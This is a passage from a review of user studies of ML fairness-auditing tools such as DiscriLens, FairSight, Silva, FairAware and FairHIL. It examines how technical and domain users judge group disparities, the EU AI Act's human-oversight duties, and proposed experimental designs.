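Research on teams mostly describes how they work, not whether their audits improve. Deng and colleagues report that designers and programme managers often act as go-betweens for technical and non-technical staff. They also cite a 2024 project in which developers and compliance specialists jointly designed a template for assessing an AI system's impact, which its users praised as practical. Startups find such arrangements harder to afford than large companies with dedicated staff do. Researchers could directly test whether teams audit better by giving individuals and mixed teams the same attributes and comparing their labels and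 reasons.

Those reasons should be in writing. If the professor had needed to write a sentence justifying each resolving attribute, he would probably have reconsidered "relationship". A record also makes it harder for an interested party to pick a convenient definition, provided it predates the results and someone else reads it.

Teams are getting better at documenting their fairness work, though progress is uneven. According to Deng and colleagues, this documentation was often missing before 2023, and one field study found that teams which had not recorded how they chose their metrics later struggled to interpret their own evaluations. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. But standards still differ between teams, records go out of date as models change rapidly, and practitioners worry that writing them will become a box-ticking exercise.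 In their interviews, Boufaied and colleagues also found gaps in how projects document fairness requirements.

### The duty of oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and education. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Article 14 requires the system's provider to enable these people to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

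These abilities mostly concern the system itself. The two articles do not specify whether competence includes knowledge of the domain or of discrimination law. A loan officer could have every ability on the list without having to decide whether account status justifies a gap between women and men, so an organisation that wants its overseers to make this judgement will have to ask for it separately.

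Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and according to reports they will now apply to uses such as hiring and lending from December 2027.

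## Tests with users trained in machine learning

An organisation that wants its staff to judge whether a gap is justified needs evidence that a tool helps them do so. But the early user tests, from 2019 to 2022, mostly measured only whether people with a technical education could read the charts and liked the tool.

| Tool | Participants | Compared with | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSight (2019) | 20, mostly graduate students in information and computer science | Google's What-If Tool | Finding information; ratings |
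| DiscriLens (2020) | 16 engineering postgraduates | An Euler diagram with a table | Accuracy and speed in reading charts; ratings |
| Silva (2020) | 30 students, half of them novices | AI Fairness 360 | Naming biased attributes; ratings |
| D-BIAS (2022) | 8 graduate students and 2 software engineers | A mock tool | Completing five tasks; ratings |
| Visual Auditor (2022) | 4 data scientists and engineers | Nothing | Ratings and comments |

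This section omits FairVis because its developers' 2019 paper contains no user test. The paper instead describes two scenarios with imaginary data scientists, one of whom reaches the conclusion about COMPAS that ProPublica had already published.

### DiscriLens against an Euler diagram

After a 20-minute tutorial, Wang and colleagues had every participant use both DiscriLens and the baseline. They asked four kinds of question:

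- How does the degree of discrimination compare under different settings of the resolving attributes?
- Which person faces the largest discrimination?
- In which subgroup does the degree of discrimination vary?
- Which person do two models both discriminate against?

Participants were significantly faster with DiscriLens than with the baseline. They were also significantly more accurate, except when looking for the largest discrimination in the dataset with few flagged subgroups (p = 0.09). The recorded times probably understate the speed difference, because some people gave up on hard questions when using the baseline.

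Ten of the 16 participants said that DiscriLens seemed complicated at first glance, but the group rated it easier to understand than the baseline, a result the researchers had not expected. With the baseline, 12 people went back and forth between the answer options and checked each against the display, whereas ten people using DiscriLens worked out an answer from the charts before they chose an option.

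The baseline was weak, however. Wang and colleagues thought it unfair to compare DiscriLens with FairVis, FairSight or Fairlearn, which have different goals, so the result doesn't help an auditor choose between DiscriLens and FairVis. They used an Euler diagram instead, with a table that users could search, sort and filter. Yet in their own survey of chart types, they rated Euler diagrams unsuitable for customising the definition of discrimination and for comparing models. The questions about resolving attributes and about two models depend on those functions, so the baseline was at a disadvantage on half the test.

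Each participant also used one tool with the income data and the other with the student data, so the comparison within each dataset is between different people, about eight per tool if the split was even. The advantage appeared too consistently to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, and so is how much of it came from RippleSet.

### FairSight against the What-If Tool

Ahn and Lin compared FairSight with the What-If Tool, a rival that practitioners might really use. Participants had a 25-minute tutorial and 15 minutes to explore the two systems, then worked on a lending task like the fictional Julia's. The What-If Tool supported only nine of the 15 questions, so the researchers compared accuracy on those nine. Accuracy was 95% with FairSight and 80% with the What-If Tool, or about 8.6 and 7.2 correct answers per person.

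To answer correctly, a participant had to point to the relevant information on the screen. One question was "Can you quantify the degree of fairness in the ranking outcome?", and an acceptable answer was a fairness score of 0.85. Participants could get full marks without knowing whether 0.85 was good enough or whether the score measured the right thing.

The questions also favoured FairSight, because 12 of the 15 came from its developers' own framework. The tasks differed too, with participants ranking applicants in FairSight but classifying them in the What-If Tool.

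Participants spent 80% of their exploration finding and removing biased attributes, which may be more informative than their scores. Julia discarded account status at this step, a decision that required knowledge of the bank to make well. The researchers did not score whether participants were right to discard an attribute. One participant said they had never before learned how machine learning could lead to unfairness, so a technical education had not prepared everyone to look for it.

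### Silva and its answer key

Silva's developers came closest to scoring a judgement about bias. Each student examined one dataset with Silva and another with AI Fairness 360. The datasets were the Adult income records and the Berkeley admissions. Students then reported which attributes they thought led to unfairness, and the developers compared their answers with a key:

F-score = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

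Precision is the share of the named attributes that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key's attributes that the student named. If the key lists race and gender and a student names race, gender and age, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and the F-score is 0.8. The average F-score was 0.63 with Silva and 0.35 with AI Fairness 360, a significant difference. Silva marks attributes that it suggests are sensitive, so students may have scored higher with it partly because they accepted these hints.

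The answer key is open to dispute. It classifies the Adult data as biased by race and gender and the Berkeley admissions data as free of gender bias, but the Berkeley answer depends on accepting choice of department as a resolving attribute. A student who treated it as a proxy for gender would have lost marks for a defensible position.

The students with some knowledge of machine learning and fairness scored only slightly higher than the novices. Silva's developers found this encouraging, since it suggests that beginners can use the tool. But each group had only 15 people, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

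Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski (2021), in *Understanding User Sensemaking in Machine Learning Fairness Assessment Systems*, reanalysed these data. Among students who had changed their minds about which attributes were biased, those who had used Silva still did better, averaging 0.53 correct answers compared with 0.07 for those who had used AI Fairness 360. However, many of these students failed to identify any bias in the answer key.

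In a follow-up, Gu and colleagues watched 12 undergraduates think aloud as each used two of three tools, Silva, the What-If Tool and AI Fairness 360. They had screened out people who knew a lot about bias, so the results mainly concern beginners in that subject. Students tested an average of 5.4 hypotheses with Silva, 3.9 with the What-If Tool and 2 with AI Fairness 360. With the Adult data, Silva users covered 12 of the 14 attributes and What-If users about eight. But three of the eight students who used Silva preferred their other tool, and two misread Silva's causal graph and did poorly.

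It is unclear which tool led to the most accurate answers. Gu and colleagues report a "false discovery rate" of 0.54 for Silva, 0.75 for AI Fairness 360 and 0.89 for the What-If Tool, and treat a lower rate as better. But they define the rate as the percentage of attributes that a participant labelled *correctly*, which would make Silva the worst of the three. The definition is probably a mistake, but the figures need clarification before anyone relies on them.

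### What ratings can show

Ghai and Mueller wanted to know how people felt about editing a causal graph themselves, so they built a mock tool that looked like D-BIAS but appeared to do the work automatically. When a user pressed a button, the tool pretended to run an algorithm and, after a short delay, displayed the results that D-BIAS achieves when a user deletes every unfair edge. Participants therefore could not favor either tool for producing better results.

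Participants gave D-BIAS higher ratings for trust, accountability and interpretability, but found it harder to use and more demanding. The accountability result was almost inevitable, because one question was whether the credit or blame for reducing bias belonged to the system or to the participant's own input. People who edit a graph by hand naturally claim more of it than people who press a button.

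All ten participants completed five tasks in D-BIAS, including identifying proxies and removing bias, with a moderator available to help. This is a good sign for a complex interface, but if one user in four generally failed, a group of ten would still all succeed about 6% of the time. Every task also had a verifiable answer, which is possible for finding attributes on a path from gender to income but not for judging whether the influence along that path is fair.

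The higher trust in D-BIAS is not evidence of better audits, because its results could at best match those the mock tool displayed. Trust may even be a misleading goal. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, a 2025 study of visualisations that explain biased models, reports an inverse relationship between comprehension and trust. People should trust an unfair model less, and a chart that helps them understand it may well have that effect.

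The Visual Auditor study relied even more heavily on ratings. Munechika and colleagues met four Fiddler AI employees by video for an hour each. After a tutorial, the employees explored lending or income data while thinking aloud. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the tool an average of 6.75 for helping them understand bias, 5.5 for ease of use, and 6.25 for helping them mitigate bias, although its developers still planned to add more practical ways to do so.

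Four of the paper's seven authors worked at Fiddler, so the participants were rating their colleagues' product. The test had no baseline and no questions with right answers. The paper calls the four participants "domain experts", but their stated expertise was in machine learning and data science, not in lending or incomes. Their comments are more useful than their ratings. One said that large subgroups with poor performance immediately caught their eye, and another looked for clusters of overlapping subgroups to fix together.

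### Newer studies

Some newer studies have examined different users or tasks. Li and Toxtli-Hernández's 2026 experiment tested warnings for people building a model, and *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* studied HR employees and job seekers.

*FairVizARD* (Kumar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses animated maps and charts to show how ride-sharing algorithms match passengers with drivers. Eighteen people used both this tool and a dashboard of numerical metrics. They ranked two algorithms by fairness to passengers, to drivers and to the company, and explained what they meant by fairness.

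This design lets participants disagree without marking anyone wrong. They could say, for example, that an algorithm that keeps drivers in busy areas may be good for drivers and bad for passengers elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the tool can help users expand their notions of fairness. However, the study was exploratory, and without an agreed standard it cannot show that people judged better with the maps than with the numbers.

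### Reading a chart and judging a difference

Two users can read the same display correctly and reach opposite conclusions. In the admissions example, a user who accepts only test scores as a justification will correctly report a gap, and one who also accepts major will correctly report none. Both would get full marks on the kind of question Wang and colleagues asked, because it supplies the resolving attributes, so the test cannot detect a user who accepts a bad justification.

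The researchers also did not recruit people for their knowledge of the domain. An engineering student can find the darkest row in a chart of student performance without knowing why pupils miss school. The laboratory questions could not record what the professor in the DiscriLens case study contributed. He suspected that the data left out attributes related to students' performance, and he asked for a function to check whether a model would discriminate against a particular student.

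That is a promising sign of what domain knowledge can add, but it comes from one person who worked with the tool's developers, and he also accepted "relationship" as a resolving attribute. The case studies of FairSight and FairVis add no further evidence, because their analysts are fictional and have only the knowledge the developers gave them.

### A direct test of domain knowledge

Researchers could test the value of domain knowledge by giving only some participants a fact that decides the case. They would need pairs of cases with identical numbers but different histories. Suppose two banks have the same loan records, in which "no account" is more common among women. One bank lists a couple's joint account only under the husband's name, while the other lists it under both names.

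Before the test, a panel of lenders, lawyers and borrowers would agree on a principle. It could be that a bank may consider applicants' finances but not how couples register their accounts. Under that principle, account status is a proxy at the first bank and a resolving attribute at the second. The charts are the same for both banks, so users need to know about the bank to choose the right label.

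The researchers would then randomly assign people to four groups. Half would read a briefing that explained how the bank recorded accounts, and half would read one of equal length without that fact. Within each half, some would use the visual tool and the rest a plain table of the same rates. Everyone would label the attributes and give a reason for each label. The results might look like this:

| Correct labels | Plain table | Visual tool |
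|---|---|---|
| Without the deciding fact | 50% | 50% |
| With the deciding fact | 60% | 80% |

In this invented result, knowledge adds 10 points with the table and 30 with the visual tool. The 20-point difference measures how much the tool helps people apply what they know. A tool that only made charts easier to read would score zero on this measure, even if its users worked quickly.

Such a test needs more people than the early studies had. An 80% chance of detecting that 20-point difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 180 people per group if everyone judged one case. If each person judged 12 cases, and answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, about 50 per group would be enough, or 200 in total, compared with 30 in the Silva study.

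A second experiment could train loan officers and data scientists to read the charts, then give both groups the same cases without any briefing. The researchers would recruit loan officers from the bank that each case came from, and would tell both groups which bank that was. If the loan officers did no better than the data scientists, the briefing experiment would help explain why. If the briefing had helped a lot, that would suggest the loan officers did not know how their own bank recorded accounts. If it had not helped, it would be more likely that people could not use that information to choose a label.

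## Tests with users who have no technical training

The best evidence about people who know a field but not machine learning comes from hiring. FairAware is a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests job vacancies to job seekers. Its developers, mostly at KU Leuven, describe the tool and a test with 70 people in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, from September 2026. They designed the dashboard with a company of more than 15,000 employees and consulted 15 people, including inclusion experts, human-resources (HR) employees and a job seeker.

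### How FairAware scores a group

FairAware gives four fairness metrics for each group of candidates, under names meant for people without technical training.

| Name in FairAware | Technical name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance | Statistical parity | How far the group's rate of vacancy suggestions is from the average rate |
| Impact ratio | Disparate impact | The group's rate divided by the rate of the most privileged group |
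| Consistency | Consistency | The average share of each member's most similar candidates who got the same recommendation |
| What-if fairness | Counterfactual fairness | The share of members whose recommendation would change if, for example, their gender changed |

The software converts the four results to a common scale, on which higher is better, and adds them up using weights that the user sets with sliders. The result is an overall fairness score. The weights can decide which group looks worst off, as in this invented example:

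| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance | 90 | 75 |
| Impact ratio | 60 | 80 |
| Consistency | 80 | 75 |
| What-if fairness | 100 | 80 |
| **Score with equal weights** | **82.5** | **77.5** |
| **Score with 70% on impact ratio, 10% on each of the others** | **69** | **79** |

The score is also easy to misread. It is a weighted sum of four different measures, so 77% does not mean that 77 out of 100 people received fair treatment. One person wondered during the design work whether it did.

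The home page lists the three groups with the lowest scores and lets users look up any attribute or pair of attributes, such as women aged 18 to 33. On a separate page, users can change the weights and redraw the groups, for instance by choosing new age ranges or deciding how many months count as an employment gap. If a group is too small, FairAware shows only its name, its size and the words "not enough data". The developers hid the rest of the results because people in an earlier trial had overlooked a warning.

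FairAware's causal page shows a graph of seven attributes and the "fit score", which measures how well a candidate's skills match a vacancy. Thicker arrows mark stronger correlations. The page is for users who have found a gap and want to know which other attributes might have contributed to it, although they cannot determine this from correlations alone. Unlike DiscriLens, FairAware does not let users mark an attribute as a justification.

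The developers tested the dashboard on 10,000 invented candidates and 34 invented vacancies so that they would know the right answers. The fit score is the share of a vacancy's required skills that the candidate has. The developers gave women, on average, two fewer of the 18 possible skills than men, to imitate disadvantages that HR employees had described in interviews. If skills are spread at random, this lowers women's average fit score by 2/18, or 11 percentage points. Candidates aged 54 and over also got two fewer skills.

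The algorithm matches people to vacancies on skills, so a woman and a man with the same skills get the same suggestions. An auditor who accepted skills as a resolving attribute would find no unexplained gap between women and men. The developers counted the gap as bias, which is defensible, since employers may have trained women less and so left them with fewer recorded skills. But an audit needs its users to make this kind of judgement, and here the developers had made it before the test began.

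### Seventy people look for a disadvantaged group

The developers recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The HR employees had to work in hiring or inclusion and answer at least three of five multiple-choice questions about their field. After a nine-minute tutorial and some questionnaires, participants spent an average of 17 minutes on three tasks: choosing an attribute and naming the group that faced the most bias, setting the weights to match their own priorities, and looking for another attribute that might have influenced the bias.

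In the first task, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, mostly because they wrote down an attribute, such as gender, when the task asked for a group, such as women. The remaining 14 answers were wrong, but only four of them named the wrong group, and most of the others were too vague to mark as correct. So 42 of the 46 people who clearly named a group got it right, which suggests that the display worked and that many of the others had trouble with the question.

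Participants who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed (p = 0.011). Neither their scores on a test of understanding nor how well they felt they understood predicted success. The developers conclude that people need more time with the tool. That is plausible, but careful people may both take longer and write more complete answers, in which case extra time would not help careless people. Researchers would have to assign different amounts of time at random to find out.

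HR employees did no better than job seekers. The reported test statistic corresponds to 23 correct answers in one group and 19 in the other. With 35 people in each group, the study would probably have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. Years of HR experience did not predict success either. The correlation was −0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.46 to 0.19, so a strong benefit from experience is unlikely but a small one is possible.

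The developers measured objective understanding with nine questions, six of them open-ended. The median score was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards, a difference of less than half a point out of 12.5. Participants took the first test after the tutorial, so the gain excludes anything the tutorial taught them. The gain may partly reflect practice, since the questions were the same both times and no comparison group answered them twice without using the dashboard. Questions involving the weighted score carried 72% of the points, while those directly about what a metric means carried only 16%. A low test score therefore mainly shows that someone did not understand how FairAware combines its metrics.

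Only ten participants used the causal page for the third task, although the developers had built it for that purpose. Sixteen people called it the least helpful part of the dashboard. Seven called it the most helpful, but only two of them had used it for the task, and two others could not interpret the graph correctly in the test. Five people who said the graph was hard to read still got full marks on it.

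The two groups differed in what they found useful. Eleven job seekers but only three HR employees named the page for changing weights and groups as most helpful. The paper reports that sixteen job seekers and two HR employees felt overwhelmed, which makes 18, but it also gives the total as 22. The developers suggest that HR employees are more used to reading overview reports.

### What the result means for domain knowledge

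The FairAware study weakens one version of the argument that users' domain knowledge makes these tools work, because it shows that working in a field does not guarantee an understanding of fairness metrics. The HR employees' median score was well below full marks. Two who did well on the HR screening questions gave superficial answers about the dashboard but rated their own understanding highly.

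The study does not show that domain knowledge is useless for judging discrimination. To answer correctly, participants had to find the lowest score on a display that already ranked groups and coloured the results like traffic lights, which someone with no hiring experience could do. Knowledge of hiring would matter for deciding whether an employment gap justifies fewer suggestions, or whether a vacancy really requires fluent Dutch, but the scored task involved neither decision.

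Comparing the groups is also a limited test of expertise, because job seekers have relevant knowledge of their own, such as why people have gaps in their CVs. And 70% of the invented candidates were Belgian or Dutch, but the screening did not check whether the HR employees knew that labour market. A fairer test would give HR employees candidates from their own region and ask them to explain a gap as well as find it.

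### Loan officers and data scientists

Loan officers came closer to that kind of judgement in an earlier study. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) describe a tool called FairHIL in *Towards Responsible AI*. They designed it through workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists at an Italian bank. The participants examined 1,000 real, anonymised loan applications with 26 attributes. Eight loan officers and nine data scientists then tried the finished tool in individual one-hour sessions.

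FairHIL centres on a causal graph. Each attribute in the graph has small bars showing the acceptance rate for each of its values, and users can combine attributes to see subgroups or compare one application with similar ones. Nakao and colleagues let data scientists choose among five fairness metrics but gave loan officers only one, statistical parity difference, to keep that version simple. Both groups could build their own measure from the attributes in the data.

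Data scientists and loan officers wanted different things from a fairness tool. The data scientists preferred metrics that compare groups, and one asked how anybody could assess whether two people are similar. The loan officers were also concerned about groups, but they talked mostly about whether each applicant could afford the loan. Four of the eight loan officers said they would use the custom builder, and they wanted it to measure affordability. Seven of the nine data scientists would also use it, mostly to add standard metrics that FairHIL lacked.

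The workshops also show how domain knowledge can lead users to dismiss a gap. The loan officers noticed that the bank rejected foreign applicants more often than Italians. One said the difference was "not so small". Another concluded, "Nothing unusual," reasoning that Italians usually earn more. He had in effect treated income as a resolving attribute, and he may have been right, since a lender has good reason to consider income. But he relied on what he already believed about foreigners' earnings. He could have checked his explanation by comparing Italians and foreigners with similar incomes. If the gap remained, income did not fully explain it.

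One data scientist, looking at a graph in which gender affected credit risk and credit risk affected the decision, asked whether that influence was acceptable and how the bank calculated credit risk. This was the closest any participant came to stating the question that DiscriLens users must answer. The reason may be that four of the six data scientists in the workshops were heavily involved in AI fairness at work. This suggests that knowing which questions to ask about fairness is a separate skill from knowing about loans, and that the two groups would audit better together.

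In the individual sessions, everyone found FairHIL's causal graph intuitive, whereas few FairAware users opened theirs for the relevant task. This may be because a researcher guided FairHIL's users through each part of the tool. Even so, five of the eight loan officers had trouble with the term "target" (the outcome that a model predicts), and four with "sensitive attribute". They often took these terms to mean any attribute that mattered to the decision. Nakao and colleagues did not measure task success, because they considered fairness too subjective.

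### Borrowers set their own definitions

*I think this is fair*, from September 2025, went further and let potential loan applicants make the choices that normally fall to AI experts. Its 30 participants had no AI training. Each spent about 110 minutes with a researcher and a model that predicted good or bad credit from 20 attributes. Participants chose and ranked the attributes on which the model should not discriminate, then picked a fairness metric for each attribute and set a threshold, the largest departure from perfect fairness they would accept.

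The analysis covers 26 participants, who chose an average of six attributes each to protect. They most often chose gender and foreign-worker status, with 21 participants selecting each, but 15 chose whether an applicant had given a telephone number. The most common reason for protecting an attribute was that it had nothing to do with repaying a loan. Nobody chose the amount of credit requested, so the participants seem to have agreed that it was a proper basis for a decision. They agreed much less about the other attributes, and ten changed their priorities during the session.

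Twenty participants used different metrics for different attributes. None of the 128 pairings of an attribute with a metric used demographic parity, the standard metric in many toolkits. Counterfactual fairness, which FairAware calls what-if fairness, was the most popular choice, with 31 pairings. Another 28 pairings used definitions that participants devised themselves, mostly by combining existing metrics. Conditional statistical parity, used in 18 pairings, compares people who are alike in chosen attributes, as DiscriLens does. One participant chose it for the number of dependents, reasoning that a bank dealing with a large family should also look at salary or savings.

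Most of the thresholds participants set were stricter than the ones experts use. For foreign-worker status with equalised odds, the average was 3.2%, compared with the 10% or 20% that experts commonly allow. A tool could not apply such a strict threshold reliably to the 200 applicants in the study. If a model approves two groups at the same underlying rate of 70%, the approval rates observed in samples of 100 people from each group will differ by more than 3.2 percentage points about 60% of the time. Participants needed to know this before setting a threshold, because otherwise they would reject many models that treat both groups alike.

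The researchers excluded four of the 30 participants because they defined fairness differently. These four thought a fair model should use the attributes that show whether someone can afford a loan and ignore characteristics such as gender. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how people judge outcomes, but affordability was also the main concern of the loan officers who worked on FairHIL. A tool that only compares outcomes between groups does not support this view of fairness, which both experts and borrowers hold.

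### Criteria in people's own words

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, published in February 2026, the same research group first asked 18 people without AI training what fairness meant to them. The participants then saw cards explaining eight existing metrics and turned their ideas into measurable criteria. Sessions lasted about 95 minutes. If the software could not express an idea, a researcher wrote code for it during the session.

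Participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen applied an existing metric to an attribute of the participant's choice, eight combined several metrics, and six were new measures of outcomes. The other 18, the largest group, concerned how the model reaches its decisions. One participant wanted credit history to have the most influence, savings to have some, and gender and age to have none.

Thirteen of the 18 participants chose to protect groups that the law does not usually cover, such as unskilled workers or people with more than two dependents. Their choices could help an auditor who would otherwise check only sex, age and race. One participant protected applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, whereas researchers using this dataset usually protect only the young.

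Participants disagreed about how to handle attributes they distrusted. Nine wanted to keep some attributes out of the model, while eight would allow them in the data if they had little or no influence. Ten criteria only required the model to exclude certain attributes, but a model can still discriminate through proxies for them. Most of the practitioners in the tutoring experiment had relied on the same remedy, so people with technical training make this mistake too.

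Some criteria also probably didn't measure what the participants wanted. Three participants used the model's overall false negative rate, the share of all creditworthy people whom it rejects. Suppose 200 men and 100 women are creditworthy, and the model rejects 10 of the men and 20 of the women. The overall rate is 10%, which might well meet the criterion, even though the rate is 5% for men and 20% for women. A tool could reveal such differences by showing the results of every new criterion separately for each protected group before the user accepts the criterion.

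Both studies show that people without technical training can make the choices an audit requires when a researcher is there to help. They don't show that the choices were good, because neither compared them with an agreed standard or checked whether the same person would choose the same way a month later. An organisation would also struggle to give every employee or applicant an hour and a half with a researcher.

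### Maps compared with numbers

The 18 participants in the test of FairVizARD, the tool with animated maps of ride-sharing, used both the tool and plain numbers, which allows a comparison of the two. All had some graduate education and had taken a course on algorithms, so they had more technical training than FairAware's users.

Kumar and colleagues counted how many of four important differences between the algorithms each person noticed. The average was 3.38 with the maps and 3.22 with the numbers, a difference of about three observations across the 18 people. Participants found the numbers easier to use and the maps better for exploring. Those who saw the numbers first finished about nine minutes sooner, and Kumar and colleagues recommend showing summary figures before the maps.

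One participant saw on the map that one algorithm served Harlem and Inwood, two neighbourhoods of Manhattan, worse than other areas. Knowing that more Black people and people of colour lived there, the participant judged the algorithm less fair. The display showed only where requests came from, so the participant supplied the link to race. This is the clearest example in these studies of domain knowledge revealing a problem that the display alone would not have shown. But it is a single anecdote, and the auditor would need population figures to confirm it.

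Participants disagreed about what would be fair to drivers. Seven wanted equal revenue and seven wanted high average revenue, and some gave more than one answer. These aims can conflict. If all drivers earn $100 a day and an algorithm raises half of them to $160 and lowers the other half to $80, the average rises to $120 but drivers' revenues become less equal. For passengers, 14 participants wanted short detours on average and 11 wanted the algorithm to accept the same share of requests from every area.

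### Better comprehension, lower trust

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a larger study, tested how a chart's design affects what people think of a biased model. Its 818 participants answered questions about a model that recommends loans. About three-quarters of them were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it. All the participants saw charts explaining how attributes such as age, occupation and sex had affected individual decisions. In a test set, the model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

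Among the 438 people who saw one of six existing types of chart, those who understood the model better trusted it less (correlation of −0.28), mainly because they were more likely to notice the bias. When the researchers controlled for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

Three experiments then changed one thing at a time. The table gives the effect sizes, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

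| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing exact values when users point at a chart | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complex chart that makes bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first two results are reassuring because people's trust moved in the right direction. The third should concern anyone who buys an auditing tool, because people trusted the same biased model more when they saw the more complex chart, although they understood that chart almost as well as the simpler one. A vendor could therefore make a model look fairer by changing only the chart, and the change would appear as an improvement in a survey of users' trust.

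Trust also depended on self-interest. Participants trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan, or when they expected a refusal and agreed with it. This supports a precaution in *I think this is fair*, which did not tell participants how the model would rate them. An organisation that asks its applicants to audit a model should collect their definitions before telling them the decision.

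### Feeling sure and understanding

People are poor judges of how well they understand these tools. In the FairAware study, the correlation between users' measured understanding and how well they thought they understood was 0.26. If both scores roughly follow a bell curve, the more confident of two users has the better understanding about 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In the study of explanation charts, the correlation was 0.33, which gives about 61%.

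In the FairAware study, people who said they were comfortable with fairness metrics tended to feel that they understood the dashboard (a correlation of 0.51), but their test scores were only slightly better (0.20, not statistically significant). People who found the tool demanding felt less sure of themselves but did not score significantly worse. An organisation that chooses its most confident employees to run audits may therefore get people who have seen such charts before but cannot necessarily read them.

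This also casts doubt on the ratings from many of the earlier laboratory tests. When participants say that a tool helped them understand bias, they may mostly mean that it looked familiar or took little effort to use.

### Would comprehension checks help?

FairAware's developers propose building short questions into the tool. A pop-up might ask what would happen to the fairness score if a group's balance got worse, and offer "up", "down", "stay the same" and "I do not know" as answers. A user who answered wrongly would see a brief explanation. The developers argue that a confident user who has read the interface once does not provide the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires. They have not yet tested these questions.

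The question format matters a great deal. Before the tasks, participants answered a multiple-choice question about what an impact ratio of 0.75 means, then explained the metric in their own words while that question was still visible.

| Answer to the multiple-choice question | Full marks for the explanation | Half marks | No marks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| Wrong or "I don't know" | 11 | 2 | 17 | 30 |

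Of the 40 people who chose the right answer to the multiple-choice question, 16 got no marks for their explanation. An automatic check of the answers would have passed those 16 and stopped 11 others who could explain the metric well. Some of the 16 may have understood more than they managed to write, but a single multiple-choice question is still a weak filter.

The question format may also help explain why participants in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* scored an average of 88.9 out of 100 on a test of fairness concepts. Their test had ten multiple-choice questions, whereas FairAware's had mainly open ones. They had also just spent more than an hour with researchers who explained the metrics, so they probably understood more than FairAware's participants. Because the two tests used different questions, comparing the scores cannot establish how much each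 factor contributed.

Good comprehension checks are hard to write. The answer to the developers' sample question depends on the user's settings, because the fairness score does not change if the user has given group balance no weight. The developers also write, in discussing how misunderstandings could mislead a group, that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, but by their own definition the warning sign is a low ratio, below 0.8. If an answer key contained that mistake, users who understood the ratio would be marked wrong.

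Even well-written checks might not have helped more people find the disadvantaged group, because understanding did not predict success at that task. They are more likely to help with harder work, such as choosing between metrics or explaining a decision to colleagues. They would also add effort to a tool that users already rated 6.2 out of 7 for mental demand.

The checks would test knowledge of the tool, which users need for an audit, but not the ability to judge a justification. The professor who tried DiscriLens could have answered every question about risk differences correctly and still left "relationship" on his list of resolving attributes. A check of that ability could use paired cases, such as the two banks that record joint accounts differently, and ask for a reason as well as a label. Software can't easily mark the reason, so a colleague would have to read it.

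FairAware's developers also suggest that groups give more weight to the opinions of people who pass a check. This could stop someone who is confident but mistaken from steering the discussion. However, it could also silence a job seeker who cannot define consistency but knows why carers have gaps in their CVs. It would be safer to use the checks to decide who needs an explanation, and to let everyone take part after those people have had one.

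Researchers could test the checks by giving them to a random half of FairAware's users and then asking everyone to audit a new case without help. They would need about 80 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 60% to 80%. They should score both the group people name and their reasons for accepting or rejecting a gap, because otherwise people could again score well just by reading the lowest number on the screen.
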